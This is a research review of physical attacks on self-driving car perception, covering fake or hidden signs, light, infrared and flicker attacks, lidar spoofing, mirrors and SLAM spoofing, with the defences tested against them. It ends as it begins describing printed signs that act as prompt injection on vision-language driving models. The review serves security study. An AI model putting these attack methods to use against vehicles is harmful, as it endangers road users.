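In November 2025, Ma, Wang and colleagues tested the prediction about fake signs on real cars in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*. They used an image generator to make posters that resemble street art or advertising but that a detector classifies as road signs. They drove two production cars past the posters, ten times for each arrangement. One car displayed a 5 km/h speed limit and the other a "children crossing" sign, and the overall success rate was 97%. After each run, they moved the car away and made sure it no longer stored the fake sign, so one success couldn't carry over into the next.

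The success rates of 97% for fake signs and 6.67% for hidden ones are consistent with memorization. They are hard to compare directly because the attacks, cars and signs were all different. Two members of the earlier team also worked on this study, so the two studies aren't fully independent. Success again meant that the sign appeared on the display, and the study doesn't report that either car slowed down.

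In outdoor tests on models, the posters worked in 83.3% of frames on average. The fake stop sign worked in 85.4% of frames in sunshine but in only 47.8% at night. The disguise was also imperfect, since 21% of the 121 people who looked at the images thought they showed a real sign, and only 41% thought such an image was likely to appear in daily life.

Ma and colleagues also tested the fake stop sign in a driving simulator, where the car stopped needlessly in all ten runs. Three older kinds of fake sign never made it stop. According to the team, the new poster worked better mainly because the car recognised it from much farther away and had time to react.

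Another simulator study suggests that a brief glimpse of a fake sign isn't always enough to stop a car. In *Dynamic Deception*, Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026) hid a stop-sign pattern in a picture of a flower on pedestrians' shirts. One pedestrian never stopped the simulated car in ten runs, although the pattern did affect the car's perception. Two pedestrians who each wore half of the pattern also failed when they stood still. When they walked along with the car and stayed in view, it stopped in up to 50% of runs. That driving software needed a lasting false detection, so memorization helps fake signs only in cars that store a sign after a short look.

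Much of the other recent work tests only the model, not a whole car. In *The Outline of Deception*, Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025) placed patterns along the edge of a sign, where people are less likely to notice them, and reached success rates of up to 90%. They attacked four classifiers with image files, then photographed A4 prints with a phone and cropped the pictures. This is the same level of evidence as the original RP2 study eight years earlier, and it provides little information about how a car on the road would respond.

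RP2 still works on academic classifiers. *Distilling Vision-Language Models for Robust Traffic Sign Perception in Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a test with two printed bars on a real 35 mph sign, photographed from less than five metres away. Four ordinary classifiers got 6 of 16 photographs right. With the study's proposed training method, they got 12 right. This measured improvement is small, and it lacks the guarantee that certified defences offer against any patch up to a given size. The test also didn't include an attacker who designs a new pattern against the improved classifiers.

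Timing matters when a patch is meant to hide a sign from a car. For *AdROD* (2026), researchers put a printed patch on a stop sign on a private road and filmed it from an approaching vehicle, starting 20 metres away. The patch had no effect on an ordinary YOLO detector until frame 126. If the detector recognised the sign before then, a car with spatial memorization would already have stored it, and the patch would have worked too late.

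An attacker can shine light on a sign instead of using a printed sticker or poster. In *The Spectrum Strikes Back*, Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues (2026) used near-infrared light, which people can't see, against 12 sign-reading models at up to 20 metres.

### Maps as a check on signs

A map gives a car a second source of information about signs. If the map lists a stop sign at a junction, the car can stop there even if stickers keep its camera from detecting the sign. Robotaxis already use detailed maps, which is one reason results from driver-assistance cars may not apply to them.

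Most ordinary cars may have no such check. Wang and colleagues searched the manuals and official websites of the 13 brands they had identified as offering camera-based sign recognition. For 12 of them, including every brand in the test, they found no indication that the cars combine the camera with any other source. This is weak evidence, because manuals rarely explain how the software works.

No map contained the temporary signs on the roof, so maps can't explain the 28 failures. For the same reason, their test can't show how much a map would help, or whether the two successful attacks would work at a real junction that the car had a map of.

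Maps are less useful against fake signs. Road crews put up temporary signs and authorities change speed limits before the maps are updated, so a car can't reject every sign that its map lacks. If the car obeys the stricter of the two when the map and the camera disagree, it still stops at a hidden stop sign and keeps to 35 mph when a 35 mph sign reads as 85, but it also obeys a fake stop sign or a fake 5 km/h limit. If the car always follows the map, it ignores fake signs but may drive too fast through roadworks with a temporary limit.

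A less rigid check is whether a sign is plausible on that kind of road. A 5 km/h limit on a motorway is suspicious even if the map doesn't list individual signs. Instead of braking hard, the car could alert the driver or slow down gently while it looks for other evidence. The check would do little against a fake sign that suits its surroundings, such as a 30 km/h limit in a town.

The map can also be out of date and contradict a genuine new sign. Ma and colleagues don't say whether their two production cars had map data, but if they did, it didn't keep the fake signs off the display. None of these studies compared the same car with and without a map, so the benefit of a map remains unmeasured.

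## Can projected or flashing light fool a car's cameras?

Researchers have used lamps, lasers and LEDs to make sign-reading models misread real signs. In some tests, the models misread the signs in more than 90% of the frames filmed from a moving car. Researchers did most of this work in weak light, at low speed and with their own models, so it is weaker evidence about how commercial cars would perform in full sunshine.

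Unlike a sticker, which affects every car that passes and remains as evidence, projected light leaves no mark on the sign, and an attacker can switch it on for a single vehicle. But it has to be bright enough to show up against daylight. The camera records both together, and it lowers its sensitivity in a bright scene, which makes the projected light even fainter in the image. Direct sun can exceed 100,000 lux (the unit for light falling on a surface), compared with about 1,000 on a heavily overcast day and a few hundred in an office.

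### Images projected onto a road or sign

A projector can put a picture of a pedestrian on the road or a false number on a sign. A single camera may not be able to tell the flat picture from a real person. *Phantom of the ADAS* (Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues, 2020) used projections too brief for people to notice, according to *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain* (Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues, 2025). A brief image may be enough if the car stores a sign after one detection, as some production cars do.

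*Robust Vision Systems for Connected and Autonomous Vehicles* (Gupta and Passerone, 2026), a review of attacks on car vision, describes attacks that show phantom pedestrians, vehicles and speed limits on electronic displays instead of projecting them. These phantoms can make a car brake hard or drive too fast.

In *SLAP*, Lovisotto, Turner and colleagues (2021) projected a calculated pattern onto a real sign. Zimmer and colleagues later compared their own infrared method with it, using 100 images of stop signs and simulated light of 120 lux. The infrared method succeeded on every image, a result they describe as on par with SLAP's. But 120 lux is dimmer than most offices. A projector's visible light can also alert people nearby.

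Attackers can solve the brightness problem by using sunlight. In one experiment described in Gupta and Passerone's review, researchers used a round mirror to reflect sunlight onto a 30 km/h sign, and a model classified it as 80 km/h. The review also covers reflective patches that stand out only in a car's headlights at night. These combine the two kinds of attack, since they work through light but leave a patch on the sign.

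The colour of the light can matter more than its brightness. Kühr and colleagues placed a spinning LED display in front of a stop sign. Blue, cyan and magenta discs caused a misreading in every frame at 5 to 20 metres, even at reduced brightness. Red, green and yellow discs never did at 5 metres, but their results varied widely at longer distances.

### Infrared light

Most camera sensors respond to near-infrared light, which lies just beyond the red end of the visible spectrum. Some of this light passes through the sensor's colour filters and appears in the image as a purple or magenta patch. Ordinary cameras have a filter that blocks infrared, but some carmakers leave it out so their cameras work better in the dark.

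In *Invisible Reflections*, presented at the NDSS security symposium in 2024, Sato, Bhupathiraju and colleagues aimed an infrared laser at a traffic sign instead of at the car, so they didn't have to follow a moving camera with the beam. A search program chose the size, strength and position of the spot. Indoors, at 100 lux and a distance of 3 metres, every model they tested misread or missed the sign in all trials.

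The position of the spot mattered a lot for stop signs. Randomly placed spots failed every time against three of the four models and worked 20% of the time against the fourth. They did better against speed limit signs, where success ranged from 10% to 100%.

Outdoors, the laser succeeded at least 80.5% of the time against a camera on a vehicle moving at up to 13 km/h. The laser could be up to 25 metres from the sign, but beyond that it always failed. Sato and colleagues could not choose which wrong sign the model would report.

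Zimmer and colleagues used infrared light to make a model misread road signs. They shaped a lamp's beam into a pattern calculated to produce a particular misreading and placed the lamp 2 metres from the sign. They drove past in a car park at 30 km/h, starting 30 metres away, in ambient light of about 1,000 lux. The model read a speed limit sign as a lower limit in 98% of frames and a stop sign as a speed limit sign in 84.5%.

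In their simulations, the attack's success depended strongly on the weather and the time of day. The success rate for making a stop sign look like a speed limit sign fell from 76% at 10 lux to 69% at 2,000 lux, and to 15% near the simulations' upper limit of 5,000 lux, which is far dimmer than direct sunlight.

Kühr and colleagues also built an infrared version of their spinning display. The camera needs a long exposure to record the whole disc, so the display can't work in bright daylight. In an indoor car park, with the car moving at no more than 10 km/h, seven models misread a speed limit sign in 23% to 98% of frames, depending on the model and the run.

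In a separate stationary test, most of the models read the stop sign correctly at 5 metres but not from farther away. A car at 50 km/h covers 5 metres in about 0.4 seconds, so a correct reading at that distance would come too late for the car to stop.

People can't see infrared light, so a driver still sees the true sign. This makes the attack hard to detect, but an attentive driver can notice the car's mistake and brake.

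It is unclear how many cars are exposed. Zimmer and colleagues write that most modern vehicles often lack the filter, while Sato and colleagues say that manufacturers seldom disclose this. Both give the Tesla Model 3 as an example, citing the same 2021 study. The choice of test cameras also made the attacks easier. Kühr and colleagues used a general-purpose camera without a filter, as Zimmer and colleagues did in most of their tests, and Sato and colleagues removed the filter from one of their two automotive cameras.

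### Flicker and the rolling shutter

Most car cameras have a rolling shutter, which exposes the image row by row, usually from top to bottom. If a lamp changes brightness while this happens, some rows receive more light than others and stripes appear in the image. People don't notice flicker above roughly 50 to 90 flashes per second, so a lamp that flashes faster than that looks steady to them.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles*, calculate the brightness of a point in row v. In simplified form, their equation is

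I(v) = A + B · g(v), where g(v) = (1/T) ∫ f(t) dt, from t = vr to t = vr + T

The surrounding light alone gives brightness A, and the lamp adds B at full power. Here f(t) is the lamp's output at time t on a scale from 0 to 1, r is the delay between one row and the next, and T is the exposure time. So g(v) is the lamp's average output while row v collects light.

If A is much larger than B, the stripes are faint, so daylight is a problem here too. If T is long, each row averages over several flashes and the stripes blur together. Flicker attacks therefore work best with short exposures, whereas Kühr and colleagues' spinning display needs long ones.

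A moving car makes the attack harder, because the stripes drift and the sign grows in the image. Guo and colleagues built a system called GhostStripe that tracks the approaching car and adjusts the flicker to match. They tested it on a real road on a partly cloudy day, with a stop sign and a car moving at about 10 km/h. They used a camera that the Chinese company Baidu specifies for its Apollo self-driving system, but the sign-reading model was the team's own.

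The model misread the sign in an average of 81.5% of frames when the team knew its inner workings, and in 73.4% when they could only query it. Simpler flicker without tracking caused errors in 54.5% of frames, but the wrong answer kept changing, and a car could recognise those changes as a fault.

In about 83% of frames, a second version of GhostStripe made the model output the wrong sign the attacker had chosen. This version requires clamping a sensor onto the power cable of the car's camera, and an attacker with that much access to the car could do harm more easily in other ways.

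Gupta and Passerone's review describes GhostStripe as consistently deceiving sign recognition, which is too strong. Against a yield sign, the version without the clamped sensor succeeded in 54.8% of frames when the team knew the model and in none when they could only query it.

A sensor that exposes all its rows at once would not record the stripes. Such sensors exist, but Guo and colleagues note that the rolling-shutter type is cheaper and widely used in vehicles.

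Researchers have also used the rolling shutter to attack traffic light recognition. *Fool the Stoplight* (2025) describes an earlier attack in which a laser aimed at the camera made a model mistake red for green and green for red. The attacker had to follow the car with the beam and match the camera's timing. The attack was better at changing green to red than red to green. The second error is usually more dangerous because it can make a car run a red light.

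### Filters and detection software

The most effective countermeasure in these studies was the infrared filter. When Kühr and colleagues added one to a sensor, two models that had misread every image read them all correctly. But a filter worsens the camera's performance in the dark, is hard to add to cars already on the road and does nothing against visible light.

Software can instead look for traces of the attack in the image. The results so far vary widely:

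| What the software looks for | Attack in the test | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Magenta fringes around very bright areas (Kühr and colleagues) | Spinning infrared display | Found 55% to 99% of attacks, with two false alarms in about 27,000 clean images |
| The grainy pattern of reflected laser light (Sato and colleagues) | Infrared laser spot | Found 96% of attacks, with false alarms in 6.7% of clean cases |
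| Too many separate shapes on a sign (Zimmer and colleagues) | Infrared pattern | Attack still succeeded in 2% of stationary images and 25% of those from a moving car |

A false alarm rate of 6.7% is too high for a car that passes hundreds of signs a day. If one sign in 10,000 were under attack, the software would raise about 700 false alarms for each real one. The magenta check produces far fewer false alarms, but it depends on how one sensor responds to infrared light and would need adjusting for another. Zimmer and colleagues set different thresholds for stationary and moving images using the same pictures they tested on, so their results are probably optimistic.

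General defences against adversarial examples did worse. Two kinds of image smoothing and a training method that includes adversarial examples reduced the success rate of Zimmer and colleagues' simulated attack from 95% to between 62% and 68%. Sato and colleagues tried PatchCleanser, which covers parts of an image in turn and checks whether the model's answer changes. It gave a wrong guarantee in at least 33.5% of cases. Covering part of a speed limit sign can hide a digit, so the answer may change even when nobody has tampered with the sign.

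In *Blinded by the Beam*, Solanki, Amiri and colleagues (2026) studied fixed laser patterns, such as bright streaks and green circles. Earlier laser attacks needed constant adjustment, but these patterns reduced recognition accuracy without it. They also interfered with how camera and lidar data were combined. Simple image filters and colour checks detected the obvious patterns, while subtler ones required shape analysis.

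Solanki and colleagues' combined detector was more than 90% accurate on a compact computer. This shows such a check can run in real time, but at 30 frames per second, an error rate near 10% would mean up to three wrong decisions a second. Combining several frames could reduce the errors, unless the detector makes the same mistake in each.

None of the infrared or flicker tests described above used the sign-reading software of a commercial car. Stickers that fooled academic models rarely worked on commercial cars, and light attacks may also be much less effective on them.

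### Glare and emergency lights

Strong light can also degrade an image without a calculated pattern. Zhang and colleagues list an attack that uses strong light to distort a camera's depth estimate, which can make a car brake or drift. Flashing emergency lights are a more familiar source of glare, and the evidence about them applies more closely to production cars.

*PaniCar* (Feldman, Shams and colleagues, 2025) starts with 16 documented crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. These were accidents, not attacks, and investigators identified driver distraction as a primary cause. The team wanted to know whether the vehicles' emergency lights had also made them harder to detect.

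Researchers fitted emergency lights to a car and filmed it with the cameras of seven commercial driver-assistance systems, including a 2023 Tesla Model 3. They ran four open-source object detectors on the videos. A detector gives each object a confidence score between 0 and 1, and the driving software ignores objects below some threshold. In the Tesla footage, one detector gave the filmed car a score of 0.98 with the emergency lights off and 0.03 in a frame with them on. The scores rose and fell in time with the flashing, about 1.3 times a second. Three tracking programs failed to make up for the lost detections.

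The effect depended on the colour of the lights and the brightness of the surroundings. With red and blue lights, one detector's score fell below 0.4 in 20% of frames, but blue lights alone hardly affected it. In another test, from 5 metres away, the same detector's lowest score was 0.59 in darkness and 0.95 in daylight of 160,000 lux. With a threshold of 0.5, it would still have detected the car in both conditions.

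Feldman and colleagues did not have access to Tesla's own detector and acknowledge that their findings may not explain the crashes. NHTSA told them it knew of some driver-assistance systems that "have not responded appropriately" to flashing emergency lights in certain circumstances. Tesla replied that adversarial changes to the environment were outside the scope of its programme of rewards for reporting flaws.

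Existing programs for removing glare made the images look better but hardly improved detection, and they were too slow for driving. The team's defence, Caracetamol, keeps the original detector and adds a second one trained on images with emergency lights, along with a filter that removes the glare. On videos of real emergency vehicles, it raised the average confidence score of two detectors by 0.20 and their lowest scores by 0.33. It processed 30 to 50 frames per second, fast enough for a driver-assistance camera.

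## Can a lidar be made to report false objects or miss real ones?

Researchers have hidden a pedestrian from the lidar of a car travelling at 60 km/h. They have also made a self-driving test vehicle hit a mock car at walking pace. Newer lidars have features that block or weaken some of these attacks, though engineers designed those features to prevent interference between lidars rather than to stop attackers.

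### How a lidar measures distance

A lidar calculates the distance to an object from the echo of a laser pulse:

d = ct/2

where c is the speed of light, about 300,000 kilometres per second, and t is the time between sending the pulse and receiving the echo. The formula divides by two because the light travels there and back. An echo after 100 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) means that the object is 15 metres away, and a timing error of 10 nanoseconds moves it by 1.5 metres. The direction comes from where the lidar was pointing when it fired.

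A simple lidar receiver registers any strong enough pulse of the right wavelength, whoever sent it. *DisorientLiDAR* (2025) explains that the sensor accepts a false pulse as legitimate because the pulse travels through the same physical channel as a genuine echo.

In an injection attack, the attacker times the false pulses to match echoes from the surface of an object that isn't there. In a removal attack, the false pulses replace the echoes from a real object, so its points scatter or land somewhere else. Most lidars ignore very short distances as unreliable, so some removal attacks move the points into that range. In both attacks, a false pulse changes only a point's distance, because the lidar's orientation sets the direction.

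### The limits of early attacks

In the first attack, in 2015, researchers recorded the lidar's pulses and sent them back. A returned pulse can't arrive earlier than a real echo from the attacker's device, so the false object always appeared behind that device. To place an object closer to the car, later teams had to predict when the lidar would fire next, which they could do because older lidars fire in a fixed pattern.

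These teams could inject far fewer points than the roughly 2,000 that a real car close ahead produces. The number rose from about 10 in 2017 to about 200 in 2020, according to *LiDAR Spoofing Meets the New-Gen* (Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues, 2023). The attacks still fooled some detectors, which accept small clusters of points so that they can recognise cars mostly hidden behind other objects. A later laser system could inject up to 4,200 points, according to *ATLAS* (2026), a benchmark that simulates such attacks on recorded driving data.

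Earlier experiments were also limited in distance and speed. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues list eight earlier physical studies in *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*. Seven tested attacks at 1 to 10 metres and one at 15 metres. Most used a stationary lidar, and the fastest approaching target moved at 5 km/h. None attacked a vehicle controlled by self-driving software.

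### What newer lidars resist

Nearly all the early work used one lidar model, the Velodyne VLP-16. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues examined nine models, three older and six newer, and presented the results at the NDSS security symposium in 2024. Each newer model had one of two protective features.

Timing randomisation varies the interval between pulses, so an attacker can't predict when the next one will come. On one newer lidar, the Livox Horizon, the interval varied by about 0.3 microseconds. By the formula above, that spreads the false points over 45 metres, so they don't form the shape the attacker planned.

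Pulse fingerprinting lets the lidar recognise its own light. The team found that the Hesai XT32 sends two pulses for each measurement. It probably varies the gap between them and accepts an echo only if the gap matches, though the manufacturer does not document this.

The team tried to inject false points into seven of the lidars. They could inject a chosen shape only on the VLP-16, where they placed more than 6,000 points and could draw a recognisable car or person. The other older lidar in this test fires two lasers at once, so its false points came in pairs at the same distance. The newer lidars showed only random points, more than 19,000 on the Horizon and 113 on the XT32.

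To test whether such points would still fool a detector, the team added simulated false cars to a recorded street scene. Five detectors trained on the same data accepted the false car in 80% to 100% of cases without randomisation, but in only 16% to 34% on average with it. The simulations may overstate the protection, because their distance errors are about twice what d = ct/2 gives for the measured firing times.

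The data used to train a detector mattered as much as the lidar. One detector still accepted every false car when the team used a version trained on a different public dataset. That version could recognise a car from as few as 10 points, which made it easy to fool with false points but made real cars harder to hide from it. A developer who tunes a detector against one kind of attack may therefore weaken it against the other.

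Attacks that remove real objects were harder to prevent. The existing method relied on predicting the lidar's timing and failed on all the newer models, so the team developed one that needs no prediction. It sends pulses faster than the lidar does, so a false pulse interferes with every measurement and the points scatter at random. In an outdoor test, the detector from Baidu's Apollo driving system missed five real cars for more than 10 seconds.

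The team then simulated the effect on a car that drove towards a stationary vehicle at 40 km/h under Apollo's control. They ran each combination ten times:

| Lidar | Protective feature | Collisions when the attack began 10 m away | 15 m away | 20 m away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Velodyne VLP-16 | None | 0 | 6 | 10 |
| Velodyne VLP-32c | None | 1 | 9 | 10 |
| Robosense Helios | Timing randomisation | 0 | 6 | 10 |
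| Hesai XT32 | Pulse fingerprinting | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Randomisation did not prevent the crashes, because this attack does not depend on timing. Fingerprinting prevented them, although the attack still hid the vehicle from Apollo's detector in 32% of separate tests of the detector alone. The team thinks Apollo's tracking software kept track of the vehicle when the detector missed it.

### The road study of 2025

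A year later, much of the same team found a way around the XT32's fingerprinting. A receiver has to allow a small tolerance when it compares the gap between two pulses. If that tolerance is Tα and the attacker's pulses arrive at intervals of TA, the chance of an accidental match is roughly

min(1, Tα/TA)

A laser that fires faster therefore matches more often, but it also overheats and weakens. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues avoided this by firing rapidly only while the lidar scanned the object they wanted to hide. In a stationary outdoor test, Apollo's detector missed a car 12 metres from an XT32 lidar 98% of the time over 15 seconds.

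They also tested the attack on a private test road. A person drove a car with a lidar on its roof at speeds from 10 to 60 km/h, four times at each speed. The attack device stood at the roadside, tracked the lidar automatically and attacked it from about 110 metres away. The goal was to hide a pedestrian who stood 10 metres in front of the device and 2 metres to the side of the lane.

The study's main result is that its removal attack succeeded at least 96% of the time with the car travelling at 60 km/h, down to 20 metres from the pedestrian. That is the car's braking distance at this speed, excluding reaction time. The car covers 17 metres in a second, so if the pedestrian first appears on the lidar at 20 metres, it can stop in time only by braking almost at once.

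The 96% applies to a Livox Horizon with its manufacturer's own detector. The Horizon has timing randomisation but no fingerprinting. The team also tested a Hesai AT128, which has fingerprinting, with Apollo's detector. The table shows how often each detector missed the pedestrian, with the car at 60 km/h in the attack runs:

| Distance to the pedestrian | Horizon, under attack | Horizon, no attack | AT128, under attack | AT128, no attack |
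|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10–20 m | 85% | 0% | 72% | 50% |
| 20–30 m | 96% | 0% | 50% | 51% |
| 30–40 m | 100% | 0% | 87% | 47% |
| 40–50 m | 100% | 11% | 100% | 30% |
| 50–60 m | 100% | 6% | 100% | 0% |
| 60–70 m | 100% | 24% | 100% | 0% |

On the Horizon, the attack clearly caused the misses at 20 to 40 metres, because the detector never missed the pedestrian at that range without it. On the AT128, the detector missed the pedestrian just as often at 20 to 30 metres without an attack. The effect was clearest beyond 50 metres, where the detector always found the pedestrian without an attack and never did under attack. The team says the attack weakened at shorter distances because the attack device sometimes failed to pick up the lidar's signal.

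The attackers' device only had to aim from side to side, because the road was straight and flat and they knew the height of the lidar. A bumpy or winding road would require vertical aiming too, though cars tend to drive more slowly there. Rain could also change the result, and Capraru, Lupu and colleagues say research has largely overlooked its effect on lidar attacks.

At 60 km/h, the team could also inject a false wall into an older lidar, the VLP-32c. The wall averaged about 1,000 points when it was 20 to 30 metres away. The attack relied on the lidar's predictable firing pattern, so randomising the timing should prevent it.

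These high-speed tests showed only what the sensor and detector reported. To test how a self-driving vehicle would react, the team used a small development vehicle with a VLP-32c, controlled by the open-source driving software Autoware.ai. Without an attack, it stopped 7 metres before an inflatable mock car the size of an SUV. Under the removal attack, it failed to detect the mock car and drove into it at up to 5 km/h. In a separate run at up to 15 km/h, it stopped in front of a false wall and stayed there throughout the attack.

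This was a closed-loop test on a real vehicle, but with an old lidar that has neither protective feature. The software found obstacles by grouping nearby points, not with a neural network. Sato, Suzuki and colleagues think a similar crash at high speed is very likely feasible. Their evidence supports this for a car that relies on a vulnerable lidar, but none of their tests combined high speed, a newer lidar and a car that drove itself. Other sensors might have detected the obstacle. Zhang and colleagues trace how a missed object leads to a collision when lidar dominates the sensor fusion.

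### The price of stronger authentication

A lidar could use a more complex fingerprint, with more pulses for each measurement, so that a false signal would be less likely to match by accident. But eye safety limits the laser power a lidar can emit over a given time. If it splits this power among N pulses, each gets 1/N of it, and Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues estimate that

range with N pulses ≈ range with one pulse / √N

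A lidar that can detect objects 200 metres away with one pulse would reach about 141 metres if it split the same power equally between two pulses, and 100 metres with four. At 100 km/h, losing 100 metres of range means 3.6 seconds less warning. A designer can keep the range by giving every pulse full power, but each added pulse then raises the total power, which may harm people's eyes.

The team suggests that this conflict might be eased by codes that need fewer pulses, or by a wavelength of around 1,550 nanometres, which the human eye tolerates better. A tighter tolerance for the gap between pulses would also make accidental matches rarer. Fingerprinting differs widely between products. The Livox Mid-360 has it, but the simple removal method from 2024 still erased all the points in the attacked area.

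Timing randomisation hardly affects a lidar's power, range or speed, and the team recommends it for all future lidars, with as much variation as possible. It protects against false objects, but removal attacks require additional defences.

The removal methods leave a patch of random points that rarely occurs in ordinary driving. Software could detect this pattern and slow the car down. This would be safer than treating the missing object as free space, though an attacker could still use the attack to hold up traffic. Recovering the hidden object is much harder, because a jammed point cloud is almost pure noise, according to *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks via Full-Waveform Representation* (2026).

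### Mirrors

An attacker can also mislead a lidar without a laser. A mirror sends the lidar's pulse off in another direction. If the pulse hits an object and returns by way of the mirror, the lidar calculates the distance as if the light had travelled in a straight line:

measured distance = lidar to mirror + mirror to object

If a mirror 6 metres from a lidar reflects its pulse onto a wall 4 metres from the mirror, the lidar reports a surface 10 metres away, behind the mirror. If the reflected pulse hits only the ground or never returns, whatever stands behind the mirror is missing from the scan.

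Timing randomisation and fingerprinting are unlikely to help here, because the returning light comes from the lidar itself. The materials cost only tens of dollars.

In *Seeing is Deceiving*, Yahia, Alla and colleagues (2025) tested both effects with a Kia Soul that carried an Ouster lidar and ran Autoware. In a closed car park, the car drove itself at 8 km/h towards a set of mirrors at a turn. Its detector reported a nonexistent vehicle with up to 74% confidence, and the car stopped. The angle of the mirrors determined whether it stopped well before the turn or braked abruptly in the middle of it.

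In the hiding test, the team put a mirror between the stationary car and a traffic cone 4 metres ahead. The cone vanished from the lidar data, and the software marked the space as free. The software also missed the mirror, itself an obstacle. The car was not driving itself in this test, so the result applies only to the lidar and the software's map of obstacles.

The study also describes a rear-end collision, but only in a simulator. A simulated car braked from about 25 km/h for a false object, and the car behind, which followed a basic rule for keeping its distance, failed to stop in time. A real driver might have stopped, depending on their attention and distance, so the simulation shows that such a collision is possible but not that it is likely.

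A thermal camera revealed both attacks, because the false vehicle had no heat signature and the mirror appeared as a cool rectangle against the warm road. But this contrast shrinks in hot weather, and thermal cameras have low resolution, so they may miss small or distant mirrors. *MirrorGuard* (2026) proposes a defence that needs no extra sensor. Its software searches each scan for large flat surfaces that could be mirrors, then removes the false points they produce while trying to keep the real ones.

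Other materials can mislead a detector through the shadows in lidar data, the empty areas behind objects that block the laser. Kobayashi, Nomoto and colleagues used materials that lidar measures poorly to create false shadows in *Invisible but Detected*. Detectors respond to these shadows but don't report them as objects.

### Electromagnetic interference and tape

Radio waves can disturb a lidar's electronics. The wires inside the lidar act as unintended antennas and pick up a signal that the circuits treat as a measurement. In *PhantomLiDAR*, Jin, Jiang and colleagues (2024) tested this on five commercial lidars and were able to distort distances, remove points, add false ones and switch some lidars off.

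Distortions of up to 10 centimetres did little harm, reducing the accuracy of five detectors by less than 8% in simulated tests on recorded data. Removing objects was more serious. With a VLP-16 lidar on a car moving at less than 10 km/h, the attack hid a vehicle in 87.2% of frames when the attackers followed the car, and in 83.5% when they stood at the roadside and the car turned. These success rates are for the sensor and a detector together, and apply within 4 metres.

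The method's main weakness compared with lasers is its short range, but it needs little aiming. In a test from 1 metre away, the antenna could point as much as 35 degrees to the side and still hide the target.

The team had to come within 50 centimetres of a lidar to switch it off. The interference triggered a safety mechanism that shuts the lidar down when it detects a serious fault, such as a stuck laser that could harm someone's eyes. The lidar stayed off until someone restarted it. A car can recognise a sudden loss of all data more easily than a missing pedestrian, but it still needs a safe way to continue or stop.

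Jin and colleagues recommend better shielding, filters and circuits that cancel interference. The added parts would make lidars more complex and expensive. They also recommend stricter standards for electromagnetic testing. All five lidars were commercially available, so existing tests had not ruled out these attacks.

In August 2026, researchers from Munich presented an attack that shifts the view of a lidar or camera with special tape placed over the sensor. Laskov (2026) points out in *Hacking self-driving cars by applying patches* that the attacker has to touch the sensor, but that both sensors are accessible from outside the car. A fleet operator could look for tape during routine cleaning, though a private owner may never check.

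### False positions

A self-driving car also uses lidar to work out where it is. The software compares each scan with earlier ones or with a map and looks for the movement that aligns them best. In its simplest form, it finds the rotation R and shift s that minimise

Σ ‖R·pᵢ + s − qᵢ‖²

where pᵢ is a point in the new scan and qᵢ is the closest matching point in the old one. Robotics engineers call the method SLAM (simultaneous localisation and mapping) when the vehicle builds its map as it goes. False points enter this sum just like real ones. They can shift the result, even if the software never mistakes them for a vehicle or a pedestrian.

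Earlier attacks on SLAM worked mainly in open places with few features. In a street full of walls and corners, the real points usually outweigh the false ones, and the software discards pairs of points that are too far apart. *D-SLAMSpoof* (Nagata, Koide and colleagues, 2026) overcomes both problems with false walls that shift the position estimate in a consistent direction. The walls move only slightly between scans, so the software still accepts them as matches.

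The researchers first simulated the attack on recorded drives, with attack devices at 100 places on each of three routes. An attack counted as a success if it caused a position error of at least 3 metres. On average across three SLAM programs, the older method succeeded in 22.8% of cases and the new one in 87.2%. An earlier analysis found that much smaller errors, 0.29 metres on an ordinary road or 0.74 metres on a motorway, may be enough for a car to leave its lane.

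The team then attacked a real VLP-16 indoors, on a small mobile rig rather than a car, and reported a success rate of nearly 100%. That figure comes from running each program 100 times on the recorded data with different random settings, not from 100 separate attacks, so it shows that the recorded attack reliably misled the software but not how often a new attempt would succeed. The VLP-16 also lacks the protections of newer lidars, and the researchers expect the attack to be weaker on lidars with randomised timing.

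Their defence compares the movement according to SLAM with the movement according to inertial sensors and wheel rotation, which a laser can't influence. It calculates

D = w₁ · (error in direction) + w₂ · (error in speed)

where w₁ and w₂ set the importance of each error. If D exceeds a threshold, the car ignores the lidar position and continues with the inertial sensors. After the attack, it restarts SLAM from its estimated position.

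In simulations, the defence detected 97% of the position errors caused by the attack, and 96% of its alarms were correct. The proportion of correct alarms would probably be lower in ordinary driving, where attacks are rare. The best weights and threshold are hard to find for an unfamiliar route, and an attack that shifted the position slowly enough might stay below the threshold. Inertial sensors can bridge only a short interruption, because their small errors add up over time.

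Mirrors could also affect positioning. *MirrorDrift* (2026) uses moving mirrors to disturb SLAM, an effect that earlier mirror studies had not measured. Randomising the timing of the lidar's pulses should offer little protection, since the mirrors reflect those same pulses, but checking against inertial sensors might reveal the false movement.

### Frequency-modulated lidars and robotaxis

A frequency-modulated lidar sends out a continuous beam whose frequency rises and falls, rather than separate pulses, and measures distance by comparing the returning light with a copy of the outgoing beam. A simple false pulse would not match that copy, so this design should be harder to spoof with the laser methods above, though mirrors would still return matching light. Sato, Hayakawa and colleagues did not include this type among their nine lidars and noted only that it might respond differently.

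They also couldn't test the lidars in Waymo's robotaxis, because Waymo builds its own and doesn't sell them on the open market. The road study used a development vehicle, the mirror study used an experimental car, and Jin and colleagues didn't test a commercial self-driving vehicle either. Robotaxis may have protections that the test vehicles lacked. Before publishing the road study, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues reported their findings to companies that develop highly automated cars with lidar.

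## Can printed words steer a vehicle whose AI reads them?

Printed signs have made AI models choose to drive at an obstacle, turn towards pedestrians and land a simulated drone on the wrong roof. The models read the signs correctly but wrongly treated them as instructions. These results come from tests with photographs, simulators and a small robot car. None of the studies below tried such a sign on a production car, where other systems might overrule the model.

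### How a sign becomes an instruction

The sign classifiers in the sticker experiments choose from a fixed list of signs. A placard with an unfamiliar sentence on it matches nothing on the list, so its meaning can't affect the answer. A vision-language model has no such list. It takes a picture and a written prompt, and it writes a reply:

y = f(p, I)

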